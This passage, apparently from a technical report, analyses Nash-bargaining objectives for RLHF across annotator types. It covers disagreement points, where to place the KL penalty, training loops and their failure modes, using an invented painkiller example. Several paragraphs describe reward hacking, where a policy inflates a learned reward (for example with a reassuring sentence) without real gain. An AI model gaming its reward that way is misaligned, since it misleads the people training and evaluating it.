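Each type has the same chance of deciding, whatever the scale of its rewards. But because the chances are equal across types rather than people, splitting a type in two changes the lottery, just as it changes the product. Setting each type's chance to its share of the annotators prevents this, and the developer should then use the same shares as exponents in the product.

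Finding the favourites also takes work. The developer can train a separate policy for each type, or sample, say, 64 responses from the reference policy and take the one each type's reward model scores highest. Searching more widely makes reward hacking more likely, so it isn't always better.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that the random-dictator point is undefined when a theory has two equally good favourites that other theories rate differently. Suppose a direct answer with a short warning is worth 10 to type 1, the same as D, and 4 to type 2. If D counts as type 1's favourite, d = (5, 5) and the Nash solution gives the types 6.7 and 6. If the answer with the warning counts, d = (5, 7), which is on the new frontier, so the types get 5 and 7. The developer could break ties in favour of the other type, but an error of 0.01 in the learned rewards can turn a tie into a preference for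 D, and the rule would then not apply.

In this example, type 1 does better when its favourite is worse for type 2, and an extreme favourite makes the effect much larger. Suppose type 1's favourite, by a slight margin, is a reckless answer worth 11 to type 1 and −19 to type 2. Then d = (5.5, −4.5) and p = 1. The trained model never gives the reckless answer, but including it in the baseline makes the model always answer directly. A refusal baseline would keep p at 0.3. Before using random dictatorship, a developer should therefore check each type's favourite answer and exclude any that would be unacceptable as an actual output.

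For dangerous requests, the lottery itself is the problem. In the forged-prescription example, d = (5, 1.5) is on the frontier, so the model helps half the time. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case where someone has 10% credence in a theory on which they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. The lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him, and the three philosophers disagree about whether that is plausible. They offer a variant that always takes the most probable option after bargaining. Applied to annotator types, it would stop a small minority from sometimes getting dangerous help, but on the painkiller prompt a type with 49% of the annotators would never get its preferred answer.

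## How the KL penalty interacts with the disagreement point

Without a KL penalty, the model in the painkiller example answers directly 30% of the time when the disagreement point comes from a refusal, 50% when it is (0, 0), and 66% when it comes from the reference policy. Developers rarely train without the penalty, and with a Nash product they have to decide where to put it. Only one of the three obvious places keeps the result independent of the scale of each type's rewards. The disagreement point also affects how far the policy moves under a given β, so a β tuned for one disagreement point can be badly wrong for another. Except where a source is named, the results below come from elementary calculus and the painkiller example, which is invented.

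### Three places for the penalty

Type i's gain is gᵢ = Vᵢ(π) − dᵢ, and KL stands for KL(π ‖ π_ref). The developer can maximise any of the following objectives over policies that keep every factor and every logarithm's argument positive.

- Penalty on the raw product: g₁ × … × gₙ − β × KL
- Penalty on the sum of log gains: log g₁ + … + log gₙ − β × KL
- Penalty inside each type's value: log(g₁ − β × KL) + … + log(gₙ − β × KL)

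Tripling type 2's rewards and its disagreement value triples the raw product but not the penalty, which has the same effect as cutting β to a third. If the objective uses the sum of log gains instead, the sum rises by log 3 for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. With the penalty inside the values, type 2's term becomes log(3g₂ − β × KL), and the penalty counts for a third as much against type 2's gain as before. A developer could give each type its own β and rescale it along with the rewards, but would then need to know the scale of each type's rewards, which the product was meant to make irrelevant.

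The raw product has another problem when gains are measured from the reference policy. Near that policy, each type's gain grows in proportion to the size of the policy change, so the product of two gains grows with the square of that size, as does the KL divergence. In the painkiller example with β = 2, the penalty exceeds the product for every policy that benefits both types, so the best policy is the reference policy itself. Tripling type 2's rewards and disagreement value doesn't change anyone's preferences, but the best policy then eliminates about 80% of the refusals. With three or more types, the product grows more slowly than the penalty at first, so training that starts at the reference policy gets no signal to move away from it, however small β is.

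Several published methods include the KL penalty in each objective's value. Tan and colleagues, whose method lets an objective get worse temporarily, subtract the penalty in defining each objective's return. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) tests a bargaining rule that weights the objectives' gradients. Each gradient includes the KL penalty, so the total weight on the penalty changes whenever the bargaining weights do. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) combine the penalised values using a family of welfare functions that has the weighted product as a limiting case, and they require every penalised value to be at least zero.

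Xiong and Singh remove the arbitrary constants by assuming that a known base policy earns the same average reward, C, on every objective. A value of zero is then C units below the base policy on each objective. This zero is also a disagreement point, so choosing C means choosing a disagreement point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* observes that designers usually leave this choice implicit.

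One advantage of putting the penalty inside the values is that β keeps its usual meaning. The best policy is the one that ordinary KL-penalised training would produce for a weighted average of the types' rewards, with weights that add up to 1. But the condition on the penalised gains can be impossible to meet. With a refusal as the baseline and β = 10, type 2 needs a penalised value above 5, and no policy gives it more than 3.9.

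The developer could also penalize the refusal policy for its own distance from the reference policy. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar symmetric penalty in Nash learning from human feedback, which penalizes each of the two competing policies for its own divergence. A policy that always refuses has a KL distance of log 5, about 1.6, from a reference that refuses 20% of the time. With β = 10, the penalty lowers type 2's disagreement value from 5 to about −11, so the baseline now depends more on β than on what type 2 thinks of refusals.

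### The best policy for the sum of log gains

The second form keeps scale invariance, and its solution is close to that of ordinary training. For a single reward R(y), *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting a derivative to zero while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. The same steps work here. Raising π(y) slightly raises Vᵢ in proportion to rᵢ(y), and so raises log gᵢ in proportion to rᵢ(y)/gᵢ. At the optimum, every response y satisfies

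r₁(y)/g₁ + … + rₙ(y)/gₙ − β × [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0,

where λ is the same for all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp[(1/β) × (r₁(y)/(V₁(π) − d₁) + … + rₙ(y)/(Vₙ(π) − dₙ))].

This is the usual solution for a reward equal to the sum of the types' rewards, each divided by that type's gain. A type that has gained little therefore gets a large weight. Because the weights and the policy depend on each other, the solution is a fixed point, a policy that the formula maps to itself.

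When the developer takes the product at each prompt and averages the logarithms, each prompt has its own weights. If the developer instead takes a single product of the types' overall gains across all prompts, the same weights apply at every prompt. In both cases the arbitrary constants still cancel if the developer measures gains from a baseline behaviour.

There is only one such policy. Each value is an average over the policy's probabilities, so the logarithm of each gain is concave in the policy, and so is the sum of these logarithms. The KL term makes the objective strictly concave, so it can't have two maxima. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same property of the penalty to explain why regularised preference games have a single equilibrium. The raw product lacks this guarantee because a product of gains isn't concave in general.

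Uniqueness requires that some policy gives every type a gain, and that policy can use only responses that the reference policy sometimes gives. As *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) explains, KL-penalised training reweights responses that the base model already supports and can't add new ones. If the reference policy never gave the cautious answer, no policy near it could be better than a refusal for type 2, whatever the annotators wanted.

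### The painkiller example with a penalty

The reference policy is the same as before, with 60% direct answers, 20% cautious ones and 20% refusals. For β = 1, the table gives the best policy under each of three baselines and its KL distance from the reference. It also gives the KL distances for larger values of β.

| Disagreement point | Best (D, W, R), β = 1 | KL, β = 1 | KL, β = 10 | KL as β grows without limit |
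|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.54, 0.34, 0.12) | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Refusal, (1, 5) | (0.32, 0.64, 0.04) | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Reference policy, (6.2, 3.0) | (0.66, 0.34, 0.00) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |

Substitution confirms the second row. The policy (0.32, 0.64, 0.04) gives V₁ = 3.24 and V₂ = 6.6, so the gains over the refusal are 2.24 and 1.6. The exponents are 10/2.24 = 4.46 for D, 10/1.6 = 6.25 for W and 1/2.24 + 5/1.6 = 3.57 for R. Multiplying the exponentials by the reference probabilities gives about 52, 104 and 7, and dividing these by their total gives 0.32, 0.64 and 0.04 again.

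Finding the policy takes more care than checking it. In all three cases, repeated substitution from a point slightly off the solution moves further away from it, because a type that gets too much in one round has too little weight in the next. Taking smaller steps or maximising the concave objective directly avoids this.

With d = (0, 0), the penalty leaves many of the refusals in place and shifts the balance towards the direct answer, which is more likely under the reference policy. With the refusal as the disagreement point, the reference policy gives type 2 a value of only 3.0, compared with 5 for the refusal. Whatever the value of β, the policy must move far enough from the reference to give type 2 more than 5 before the logarithm of type 2's gain is defined. The closest policy that brings type 2 up to 5 has a KL distance of 0.11, so the distances in that row never fall below 0.11.

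When the reference policy is also the disagreement point, the penalty has almost no effect, and p stays close to its unpenalised value of 0.66. Both gains are zero at the reference policy, so the sum of log gains is minus infinity there. The penalty for moving away is finite, since even a policy that always refuses has a KL distance of only 1.6. Any policy that gives both types a gain therefore scores higher than the reference policy, however large β is.

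The available gains are also small, about 0.4 for each type, which gives a weight of 2.5. Direct and cautious answers then have exponents of about 25, while a refusal has about 15. Refusals fall from a fifth of answers under the reference policy to roughly one in 70,000.

### Why a β does not carry over

How far the policy moves can be worked out for a large β. Start at the reference policy and take a step of size t in a direction that benefits all n types. For small t, type i's gain is t × aᵢ for some positive aᵢ, and the KL distance is k × t² for some positive k. If the reference policy is the disagreement point, the objective is

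n × log t + (log a₁ + … + log aₙ) − β × k × t².

Its derivative with respect to t is zero when β × k × t² = n/2. Since k × t² is the KL distance,

KL ≈ n/(2β).

The direction drops out, so this holds for the best direction too. There is also an exact version for any β. Moving a small fraction t of the way back from the best policy to the reference cuts every gain by that fraction, which lowers the sum of log gains by about n × t. It also reduces KL(π ‖ π_ref) by t times the sum of that distance and the distance in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π). At the optimum, the loss of welfare equals the saving in penalty, so

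KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π) = n/β.

In the example with β = 1, the two distances are 0.24 and 1.76. They add up to 2, as they should with two types. For small moves, the two distances are nearly equal, and each is about n/(2β).

Ordinary training behaves differently. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows that if b multiplies the reward in the exponent, the KL distance grows at a rate of b times the variance of the reward under the current policy. The paper calls this multiplier β, but in the notation used here it is 1/β. For a large β the policy is still close to the reference, so the variance hardly changes, and adding up the growth from zero gives

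KL ≈ (variance of the reward under π_ref)/(2β²).

The same pattern holds when the disagreement point is below the reference values for every type, with each reward divided by that type's gain at the reference policy. For d = (0, 0), the variance of this weighted reward is 0.45, so the distance is about 0.23/β². Multiplying β by 10 therefore cuts the distance about a hundredfold, compared with only tenfold when the reference policy is the disagreement point. At β = 10, using the reference policy instead of d = (0, 0) makes the distance nearly 50 times as large.

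The expression n/(2β) does not depend on the rewards, so if the developer takes the product at each prompt, training moves the policy about as far at a prompt where the types could gain 0.001 as at one where they could gain 10. Ordinary training hardly moves the policy at the first prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that its gradient vanishes when the rewards of the model's responses barely vary. Researchers usually treat this as a defect because it slows learning, but it also keeps the model from learning tiny reward differences that are only noise. Using the reference policy as the disagreement point removes this protection. Multiplying the types' overall gains across all prompts, instead of their gains at each prompt, restores some of it, because a prompt with little at stake adds little to any type's overall gain.

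### Setting a distance instead of a β

Developers can avoid much of the problem by fixing the KL distance and adjusting β to match. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that many already adjust β during training to keep the distance near a target. Gölz and colleagues show that a penalty and a firm limit on the distance are equivalent, and they compare methods under the same limit to make the comparison fair. Under a firm limit, maximising the raw product gives the same policy as maximising the sum of log gains, because the logarithm doesn't change which product is largest. The raw product is then scale-invariant too, and it loses this property only when β is fixed.

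The next table sets the distance at 0.2 for all three baselines.

| Disagreement point | β needed | Best (D, W, R) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | (0.53, 0.43, 0.04) |
| Refusal | 8 | (0.34, 0.47, 0.19) |
| Reference policy | 3 | (0.66, 0.33, 0.01) |

The values of β differ by a factor of 20, and the policies are still quite different at the same distance. A developer who compares baselines at one value of β can't tell whether a difference comes from the fallback or just from one policy having moved further. Comparing them at the same distance rules out the difference in movement.

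The refusal row shows that the policy refuses 19% of the time, even though a refusal is worse for both types than a suitable mixture of the other two answers. Shifting direct answers to cautious ones so that type 2 gets more than 5 uses most of the permitted distance and leaves little for removing refusals. If the limit were below 0.11, there would be no solution, and changing β within the limit wouldn't help. The developer would have to allow a larger distance, change the baseline, or retrain the reference policy.

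### How the penalty favours the reference policy's answers

Whatever the disagreement point, the KL penalty carries the reference policy's preferences into the trained model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows this for ordinary RLHF. With β = 1, the trained model's relative preference between two responses is the reference policy's preference multiplied by the annotators', rescaled to sum to 1. If annotators prefer tea to coffee 60 to 40 but the reference policy recommends coffee nine times in ten, the trained model recommends coffee about 86% of the time, even with a perfect reward model.

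If the reference policy gives a response almost no probability, the trained model will almost never produce it, and the preferences of people who favor it will have almost no effect. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same broad family doesn't prevent it. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from reference versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response in a pair was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more even.

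That finding is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems. Xiao and colleagues suspect response length may be responsible, since each extra token makes a particular text less probable. A cautious answer with a hundred possible wordings can be common even though each wording is rare. Whether a model neglects a view depends on the total probability of all the texts that express it, and comparing pairs of individual texts doesn't measure that total.

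With a Nash product, the disagreement point determines how strongly the objective counteracts collapse. Suppose the reference policy answers the painkiller question directly 99% of the time and cautiously 1% of the time, and β = 1. Ordinary training on the sum of the two types' rewards leaves these shares unchanged, because both answers have a total reward of 10. Maximising the sum of log gains with d = (0, 0) raises the share of cautious answers to 22%, because type 2's weight is very large when its value is near zero. If the reference policy gave the cautious answer only once in a million times, the best policy would still give it about 8% of the time, but training only on sampled responses would hardly ever sample it. With the reference policy as the disagreement point, the share stays at 1%, because that policy is already on the Pareto frontier.

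Using the reference policy for both the KL penalty and the disagreement point doesn't count it twice the way two KL penalties towards that policy would. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that penalties towards several references combine into one penalty towards a weighted geometric mean of them. If the references are identical, this amounts to one penalty with a larger β. The disagreement point enters the objective only through the types' values, so it doesn't add to β. Near the reference policy, it weakens the penalty's effect, as the n/(2β) result shows.

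But both uses of the reference policy pull the trained model towards its split between direct and cautious answers. In the example, nearly all of this pull comes from the disagreement point. The penalty with β = 1 changes the probability of a direct answer by less than 0.001, whereas with d = (0, 0) the same penalty raises the direct share of non-refusals from 50% to 61%. A type 2 annotator who objects to the demonstrations therefore has more reason to worry about the disagreement point than about the penalty.

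A developer may still have a technical reason to use the same point as disagreement point and anchor. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), which balances several training losses, first lets them compete until they reach an equilibrium. It then uses that equilibrium as both the disagreement point and a fixed anchor for later updates, on the grounds that this smooths the transition between the two phases. This justification concerns stable optimisation, so it is no reason for the types to regard the starting point as fair.

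Splitting the penalty into two parts and dropping one can also remove its bias toward the reference policy's answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the negative of the KL distance as the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability, plus the average of log π_ref(y) over the policy's responses. Only the second part depends on the reference policy. Xiao and colleagues keep only the entropy, so that the trained model's proportions match the preferences in the reward model. In the painkiller example with d = (0, 0) and β = 1, this gives (0.44, 0.39, 0.17). The two substantive answers are now almost equally likely, but the model refuses more often because the entropy term rewards spreading probability across all responses, including poor ones.

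The entropy rule also rewards gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with it, the model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is under a language model, rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. They then applied the rule only to responses that have reasonably high probability under the reference policy. This cut their measure of the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the OPT model. The reference policy now determines which responses count as normal text, but not how often each one should appear. Paraphrases remain a problem because an answer with more acceptable wordings gets more entropy, much as it got more weight in a uniform baseline.

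Removing the KL penalty reduces the variety of a model's outputs, which matters where the reference policy is already varied. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety declines steadily during training without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested this with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks that have several correct solutions. On a meal-planning task, where the starting model scored 0.91 for diversity, a penalty with β = 0.3 kept the score at 0.93 and accuracy stayed high. On a mathematical task, the same β left diversity at about 0.10, and the model solved 21% of problems within eight attempts, against 82% for a method that rehearsed correct solutions found during training. Neither paper involves annotator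 types, but the results suggest that a KL penalty protects a minority's preferred answers only if the reference policy already gives them fairly often.

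## Training on gains: the algorithm and how it fails

The formula in the previous section identifies the best policy, but substituting into it repeatedly can lead away from that policy. A developer instead trains the network in small steps and recomputes each type's weight as training proceeds. The weight is one over the type's gain, so it becomes erratic when the gain is small and has the wrong sign when the gain is negative. Most of the usual fixes implicitly move the disagreement point. The painkiller numbers are again illustrative, and derivations without a named source are elementary.

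### The training loop

For a single product over all prompts, with the KL penalty on the sum of log gains, the loop runs as follows.

1. Fit a reward model to each type's comparisons and freeze it.
2. Choose the baseline behaviour and freeze that too, for instance by saving a copy of the reference policy or fixing the wording of a refusal.
3. Set aside some prompts that training won't use. Score the baseline's responses to them with every reward model. The averages are the disagreement values dᵢ. Record their standard errors.
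4. Sample the current policy's responses to the same held-out prompts, and average their scores to estimate each Vᵢ(π).
5. Compute each gain gᵢ = Vᵢ(π) − dᵢ and each weight wᵢ = 1/gᵢ.
6. Sample responses to a batch of training prompts, give each response the reward w₁r₁(x,y) + … + wₙrₙ(x,y), and take one ordinary policy-gradient step with the KL penalty.
7. Log every type's gain and return to step 4.

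These weights are the ones in the previous section's formula, so step 6 follows the gradient of the sum of log gains. Steps 3 and 4 use the same prompts and reward models so that the arbitrary constants cancel. A developer can save computation by repeating step 4 only every ten updates or so, but the weights then lag behind the policy.

The per-prompt form needs a separate set of weights at every prompt, and a handful of samples is too few to estimate them reliably. For example, on the painkiller prompt with the refusal as baseline, the best mixture has 30% direct answers and gives both types a true gain of 2. Even if the model has already reached that mixture, about a quarter of batches of eight sampled responses show a zero or negative gain for one of the types. With 64 samples, fewer than one batch in a thousand does.

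### Two different things called a baseline

Policy-gradient programs already subtract a number that programmers call a baseline, and it is easy to confuse with the disagreement point. For a single reward, the update is the average of

(r(x,y) − b) × (gradient of log π(y|x)).

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so the gradient of log π(y|x) averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Any b that doesn't depend on the sampled response therefore leaves the expected update unchanged and serves only to reduce noise. In *S2T-RLHF*, b is a learned estimate of the value or an average over the batch. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score.

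When the objective is the sum of log gains, both numbers appear, in different places:

(r₁(x,y) − b₁)/(V₁(π) − d₁) + … + (rₙ(x,y) − bₙ)/(Vₙ(π) − dₙ).

Suppose the model currently gives the direct answer 40% of the time and the cautious one otherwise, so its values are (4, 6). With d = (0, 0), the weighted reward is 2.5 for the direct answer and 1.7 for the cautious one, so training makes direct answers more common. With the refusal as the disagreement point, the gains are 3 and 1, and the weighted reward is 3.3 for the direct answer and 10 for the cautious one, so training makes direct answers less common. The choice of b₁ and b₂ doesn't affect either result. If a developer subtracts dᵢ from each type's rewards and then adds the types together, this only changes b, and the model is still trained on the plain sum.

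GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the program standardises the combined reward, it discards the overall size of the weights but keeps their ratio. If it standardises each type's rewards first and applies the weights afterwards, the method is no longer scale-invariant. Tripling type 2's rewards and disagreement value then leaves its standardised rewards unchanged but triples its gain, so its influence falls to a third.

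### Negative, tiny and false gains

A negative gain reverses the direction of training for that type. If type 2's gain is −0.1, its weight is −10, and training pushes strongly to lower type 2's reward. Code that computes the logarithm would report an error, but code that only computes 1/gᵢ keeps running without one. Training on the raw product fails too. With two types, the product's gradient is g₂ times the gradient of V₁ plus g₁ times the gradient of V₂, so when both gains are negative, training lowers both values while the product rises.

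This can happen at the first step. When refusal is the disagreement point, the reference policy from the earlier sections (60% direct, 20% cautious, 20% refusals) has gains of 5.2 for type 1 and −2.0 for type 2, so an unguarded program begins by making type 2 worse off.

With the reference policy as the disagreement point, both gains are exactly zero when training starts, so the raw product has zero gradient and the weights 1/gᵢ are undefined. In practice, sampling error makes the measured gains slightly positive or negative. Because the two types' rewards are strongly opposed on the painkiller prompt, both measured gains are positive only about one time in twenty. Usually one type starts with a huge positive weight and the other with a huge negative one.

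Later in training, small positive gains make the size of the updates unpredictable. At the best policy for this baseline, each type gains 0.4. If the estimate of d is off by up to 0.2 in either direction, the weight can be anywhere between 1.7 and 5. An error of 0.2 is typical when the developer samples about 540 baseline responses to the painkiller prompt, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. The optimum hardly moves, since overestimating d₁ by 0.2 raises the probability of a direct answer only from 0.66 to 0.67.

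The estimated values also contain fresh noise at every step, which biases the weights upward. If a true gain of 0.4 is estimated as 0.2 half the time and 0.6 half the time, the average weight is 3.3 instead of 2.5. A type with noisier measurements therefore gets more influence than it should.

Reward-model errors have the opposite effect, reducing the influence of a type whose reward model is easy to fool. Suppose the language model learns to end every answer with a reassuring sentence that adds 5 points to type 2's learned reward, although real type 2 annotators don't care about it. The disagreement point is a frozen refusal without that sentence, so the error doesn't cancel when the gain is calculated. The probability of a direct answer rises from 0.3 to 0.55, and type 2's logged gain is 4.5, although its true gain is −0.5. Type 2's weight shrinks as the false gain grows.

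Tan and colleagues name this kind of reward hacking as a limitation of their method, and their results may include an example. One of the models they trained on a single objective scored 1.12 on the harmlessness reward model, while the model trained with their own method scored 0.18. But a language-model judge rated the single-objective model less harmless, at 8.71 compared with 9.28. The judge has biases too, but the disagreement is a good reason to measure gains with a reward model that was not used in training and was fitted to comparisons from different annotators.

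### What each remedy does to the disagreement point

Every remedy below replaces 1/gᵢ with some other weight, and one formula shows what that does. If training settles on a policy π with positive weights wᵢ, the same policy maximises the exact sum of log gains for the disagreement values

dᵢ′ = Vᵢ(π) − 1/wᵢ.

Type i's gain is 1/wᵢ when measured from dᵢ′, so its weight is correct, and the exact objective has only one maximum. dᵢ′ equals dᵢ unless a remedy is applied, in which case dᵢ′ is the disagreement point the developer actually used. Logging it takes no extra work.

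The next table compares three ways of limiting the weight to about 5. The softplus is a smooth curve that stays positive. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* uses it in place of the raw gain, because enforcing positive gains at every step of noisy training is cumbersome. It replaces a gain g by

(1/κ) × log(1 + e^(κg)),

with κ = 5, and adds a small constant before taking the logarithm. The table leaves that constant out.

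| Gain | 1/gain | Gain floored at 0.2 | Weight clipped to 0–5 | Softplus, κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| −0.1 | −10 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| −1 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |

Flooring the gain and clipping the weight are equivalent for positive gains but not for negative ones. When a type is below its disagreement value, flooring gives it the largest available weight, while clipping gives it zero weight. The floor has to be applied when computing the weight rather than inside the objective, because log(max(g, 0.2)) is flat below 0.2, so differentiating it automatically has the same flaw as clipping.

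In the forged-prescription request from the section on refusals, type 2 rates a refusal at 3 and helping at 0, so with the refusal as disagreement point the exact rule is never to help. With gains floored at 0.2, the model helps 6.7% of the time. The formula gives type 2 an effective disagreement value of 2.6 instead of 3, so the floor weakens type 2's veto just as a lower d₂ would. The softplus has nearly the same effect, and the model helps about 7% of the time. With clipped weights, type 2 has no influence once its gain turns negative, and the model always helps.

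The small constant in the softplus version can also cause training to ignore a type. The softplus shrinks quickly as the gain becomes more negative, and once it is much smaller than the constant, the type's weight approaches zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁸ and κ = 5, the weight has halved at a shortfall of about 3.4, so a type that starts far below its disagreement value may never recover.

All three limits are in units of reward, so they bring back some of the dependence on scale that the product was meant to avoid. If type 2's rewards and disagreement value triple, a floor of 0.2 is only a third as large on the old scale, and type 2's veto becomes stricter. A developer can prevent this by setting each type's floor as a fraction of the spread of that type's rewards under the baseline behaviour.

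A preliminary phase of training avoids these distortions. The developer first maximises the smallest gain, much as Chakraborty and colleagues maximise the smallest reward, and switches to the sum of log gains once every gain is safely above zero. The smallest gain depends on the types' scales, but here it only determines where the main phase starts. The disagreement point d stays the same as long as the developer doesn't recompute it from the policy this phase produces, and the KL penalty should still refer to the original reference policy. If the smallest gain never becomes positive, either the training has failed or no policy improves on the baseline for everyone. Lowering d until the program runs would hide which of these is true.

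Developers can use confidence bounds to address measurement error, for example by subtracting two standard errors from each estimated gain before computing the weight. This is similar in spirit to the algorithm of Zhong and colleagues, which uses pessimistic estimates to allow for limited data. Subtracting a margin from a gain is the same as adding it to dᵢ, so the type with the least data gets the largest increase. If the standard errors are 0.1 for type 1 and 0.5 for type 2, the refusal's disagreement point moves from (1, 5) to (1.2, 6), and the probability of a direct answer falls from 0.30 to 0.26. Some developers may want to protect a small group this way, but they should do so knowingly. The margins can also cancel all the available gain. With the reference policy as baseline and standard errors of 0.2, subtracting two standard errors for each type removes the whole 0.8 available on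 the painkiller prompt.

### Bargaining in recent training methods

In 2026, researchers tested four methods that use bargaining or negotiation in training. None trains on annotator types' gains over a chosen fallback, so they are only indirect evidence about the loop above.

| Method | Who bargains | What counts as zero | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MTL, in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* | Training objectives | Making no update | Language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters |
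| *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* | Training losses | The losses at a competitive equilibrium | A physics network and an image-style generator, no language model |
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus, by Tan and colleagues | Objectives such as helpfulness | No declared point; in effect, the current policy's value | Llama 3.1 |
| *S2T-RLHF* | Sentences of one response | Zero influence on the reward | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |

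Nash-MTL comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. The objectives bargain over each update, not over the final policy. At every step, the program computes a gradient for each objective and looks for positive weights such that

(objective m's weight) × (objective m's improvement from the combined update) = 1,

with the improvement estimated to first order. This is the condition for the largest product of improvements among updates of a given size, so the disagreement point is the current network. It amounts to resetting the baseline after every step, so losses become permanent, as they do when a developer resets d between rounds.

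Directly opposed types are a harder case. Once the painkiller model gives only direct and cautious answers, any update that helps one type hurts the other, so no positive weights satisfy the condition. Nash-MTL then has no basis for choosing among mixtures of the two answers, and the final mixture depends on where earlier updates left the model.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* gives a GRPO version of Nash-MTL that clamps the weights between 10⁻⁸ and 1,000. The main experiments used a simpler policy-gradient method, and only those on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were repeated with GRPO. The MATH-500 rewards were accuracy, clarity and conciseness, all computed by fixed rules to avoid the noise of learned reward models. With the simpler method, Nash-MTL's accuracy on two Qwen2.5 models fell by at least 0.10 from its peak while other objectives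 improved. Its accuracy also fell on both models with GRPO. On a Qwen3 model, Nash-MTL with the simpler method improved all three objectives. Most other algorithms showed the same pattern, so the choice of model mattered more than the bargaining rule.

Results on IFEval, a test of instruction following, varied a lot between random seeds. The helpfulness reward favoured answers of up to 150 words, and the conciseness reward favoured short ones.

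| Method | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 ± 0.31 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |

The ranges are standard deviations over only three seeds, but a spread of 0.31 would be expected if the outcome depends on the path of training. A fixed disagreement point would at least give the runs a common target.

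*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* does fix its disagreement point, at the competitive equilibrium mentioned in the previous section. It finds this point by dividing the network's parameters into blocks, assigning each block to one loss, and adjusting each block to reduce its loss until the gradients are small. The second phase starts from the resulting network, so all gains are initially zero, as they are with a reference-policy baseline, and the softplus gives every loss a weight of about 3.6. While the gains remain far below 0.2, the weights stay almost equal, and the method roughly minimises the unweighted sum of the losses. In the physics test, each loss measured how badly the network violated a fluid equation in one of three regions, which gave a natural division into blocks. A language model has no parameters that belong to type 1 or type 2, so someone would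 have to assign them, and the assignment would influence the disagreement point.

Pareto-Lenient Consensus uses advantages, which measure how much better a response is for each objective than the current policy's expected value. When a response is worse for one objective but better for the others overall, the method multiplies that loss by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the others' surplus grows. Subtracting the baseline b to reduce variance is harmless when an algorithm only sums the advantages, but here b also determines what counts as a loss, because the method treats positive and negative advantages differently.

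A temperature setting controls how sharply the method discounts losses. At very low temperatures, it almost completely ignores losses in some rewards whenever the others gain. At such temperatures and without a KL penalty, it settles at 50% direct answers on the painkiller prompt, but at 25% if type 2's rewards triple, so it lacks the product's scale invariance. Tan and colleagues found that low temperatures worked best when they trained for humour and helpfulness. But within that low range, humour scored 0.97 and helpfulness 1.71 at a temperature of 0.01, while humour scored 1.69 and helpfulness 0.83 at 0.05. A setting that looks purely technical can thus decide which side does better. Tan and colleagues expect the leniency towards losses to fade as training converges, but acknowledge that it might last a long time in noisy settings.

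*S2T-RLHF* scores the whole response with one reward model and uses Nash bargaining to divide that score among the sentences, so that training can credit the sentences that earned it. The method maximises the sum of the logarithms of the sentences' utilities, without subtracting a disagreement payoff from each. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the new method in about 53% of comparisons and ordinary RLHF in 36.5%, and called 10.5% ties. The paper cites the symmetry and scale invariance of Nash bargaining as advantages and notes that other rules with similar properties could replace it.

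Some sentences can have negative utilities, so the method floors them at a small positive number. It also counts how often utilities fall to zero or below. In the reported results, the floor rarely applies. A developer training on gains should keep the same count for each annotator type, because a floor that is still active at the end of training has changed that type's disagreement value.

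## Testing and defending the choice

The disagreement point matters on only some prompts. On the painkiller prompt, type 1 does better than type 2 if the baseline is the reference policy, and worse if it is a refusal. But if the model could also give a compromise answer worth 8 to each type, the Nash product would pick it whether d is (0, 0), (1, 5) or (6.2, 3.0), and so would the sum and the minimum. A reviewer can find out which of these cases the real prompts resemble by changing only the baseline.

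### A sensitivity test

The developer trains the model under several baselines, keeping the reward models, reference policy, prompts and KL distance the same. Each baseline needs a few random seeds, because a gap between two baselines means little if two runs with the same baseline differ just as much.

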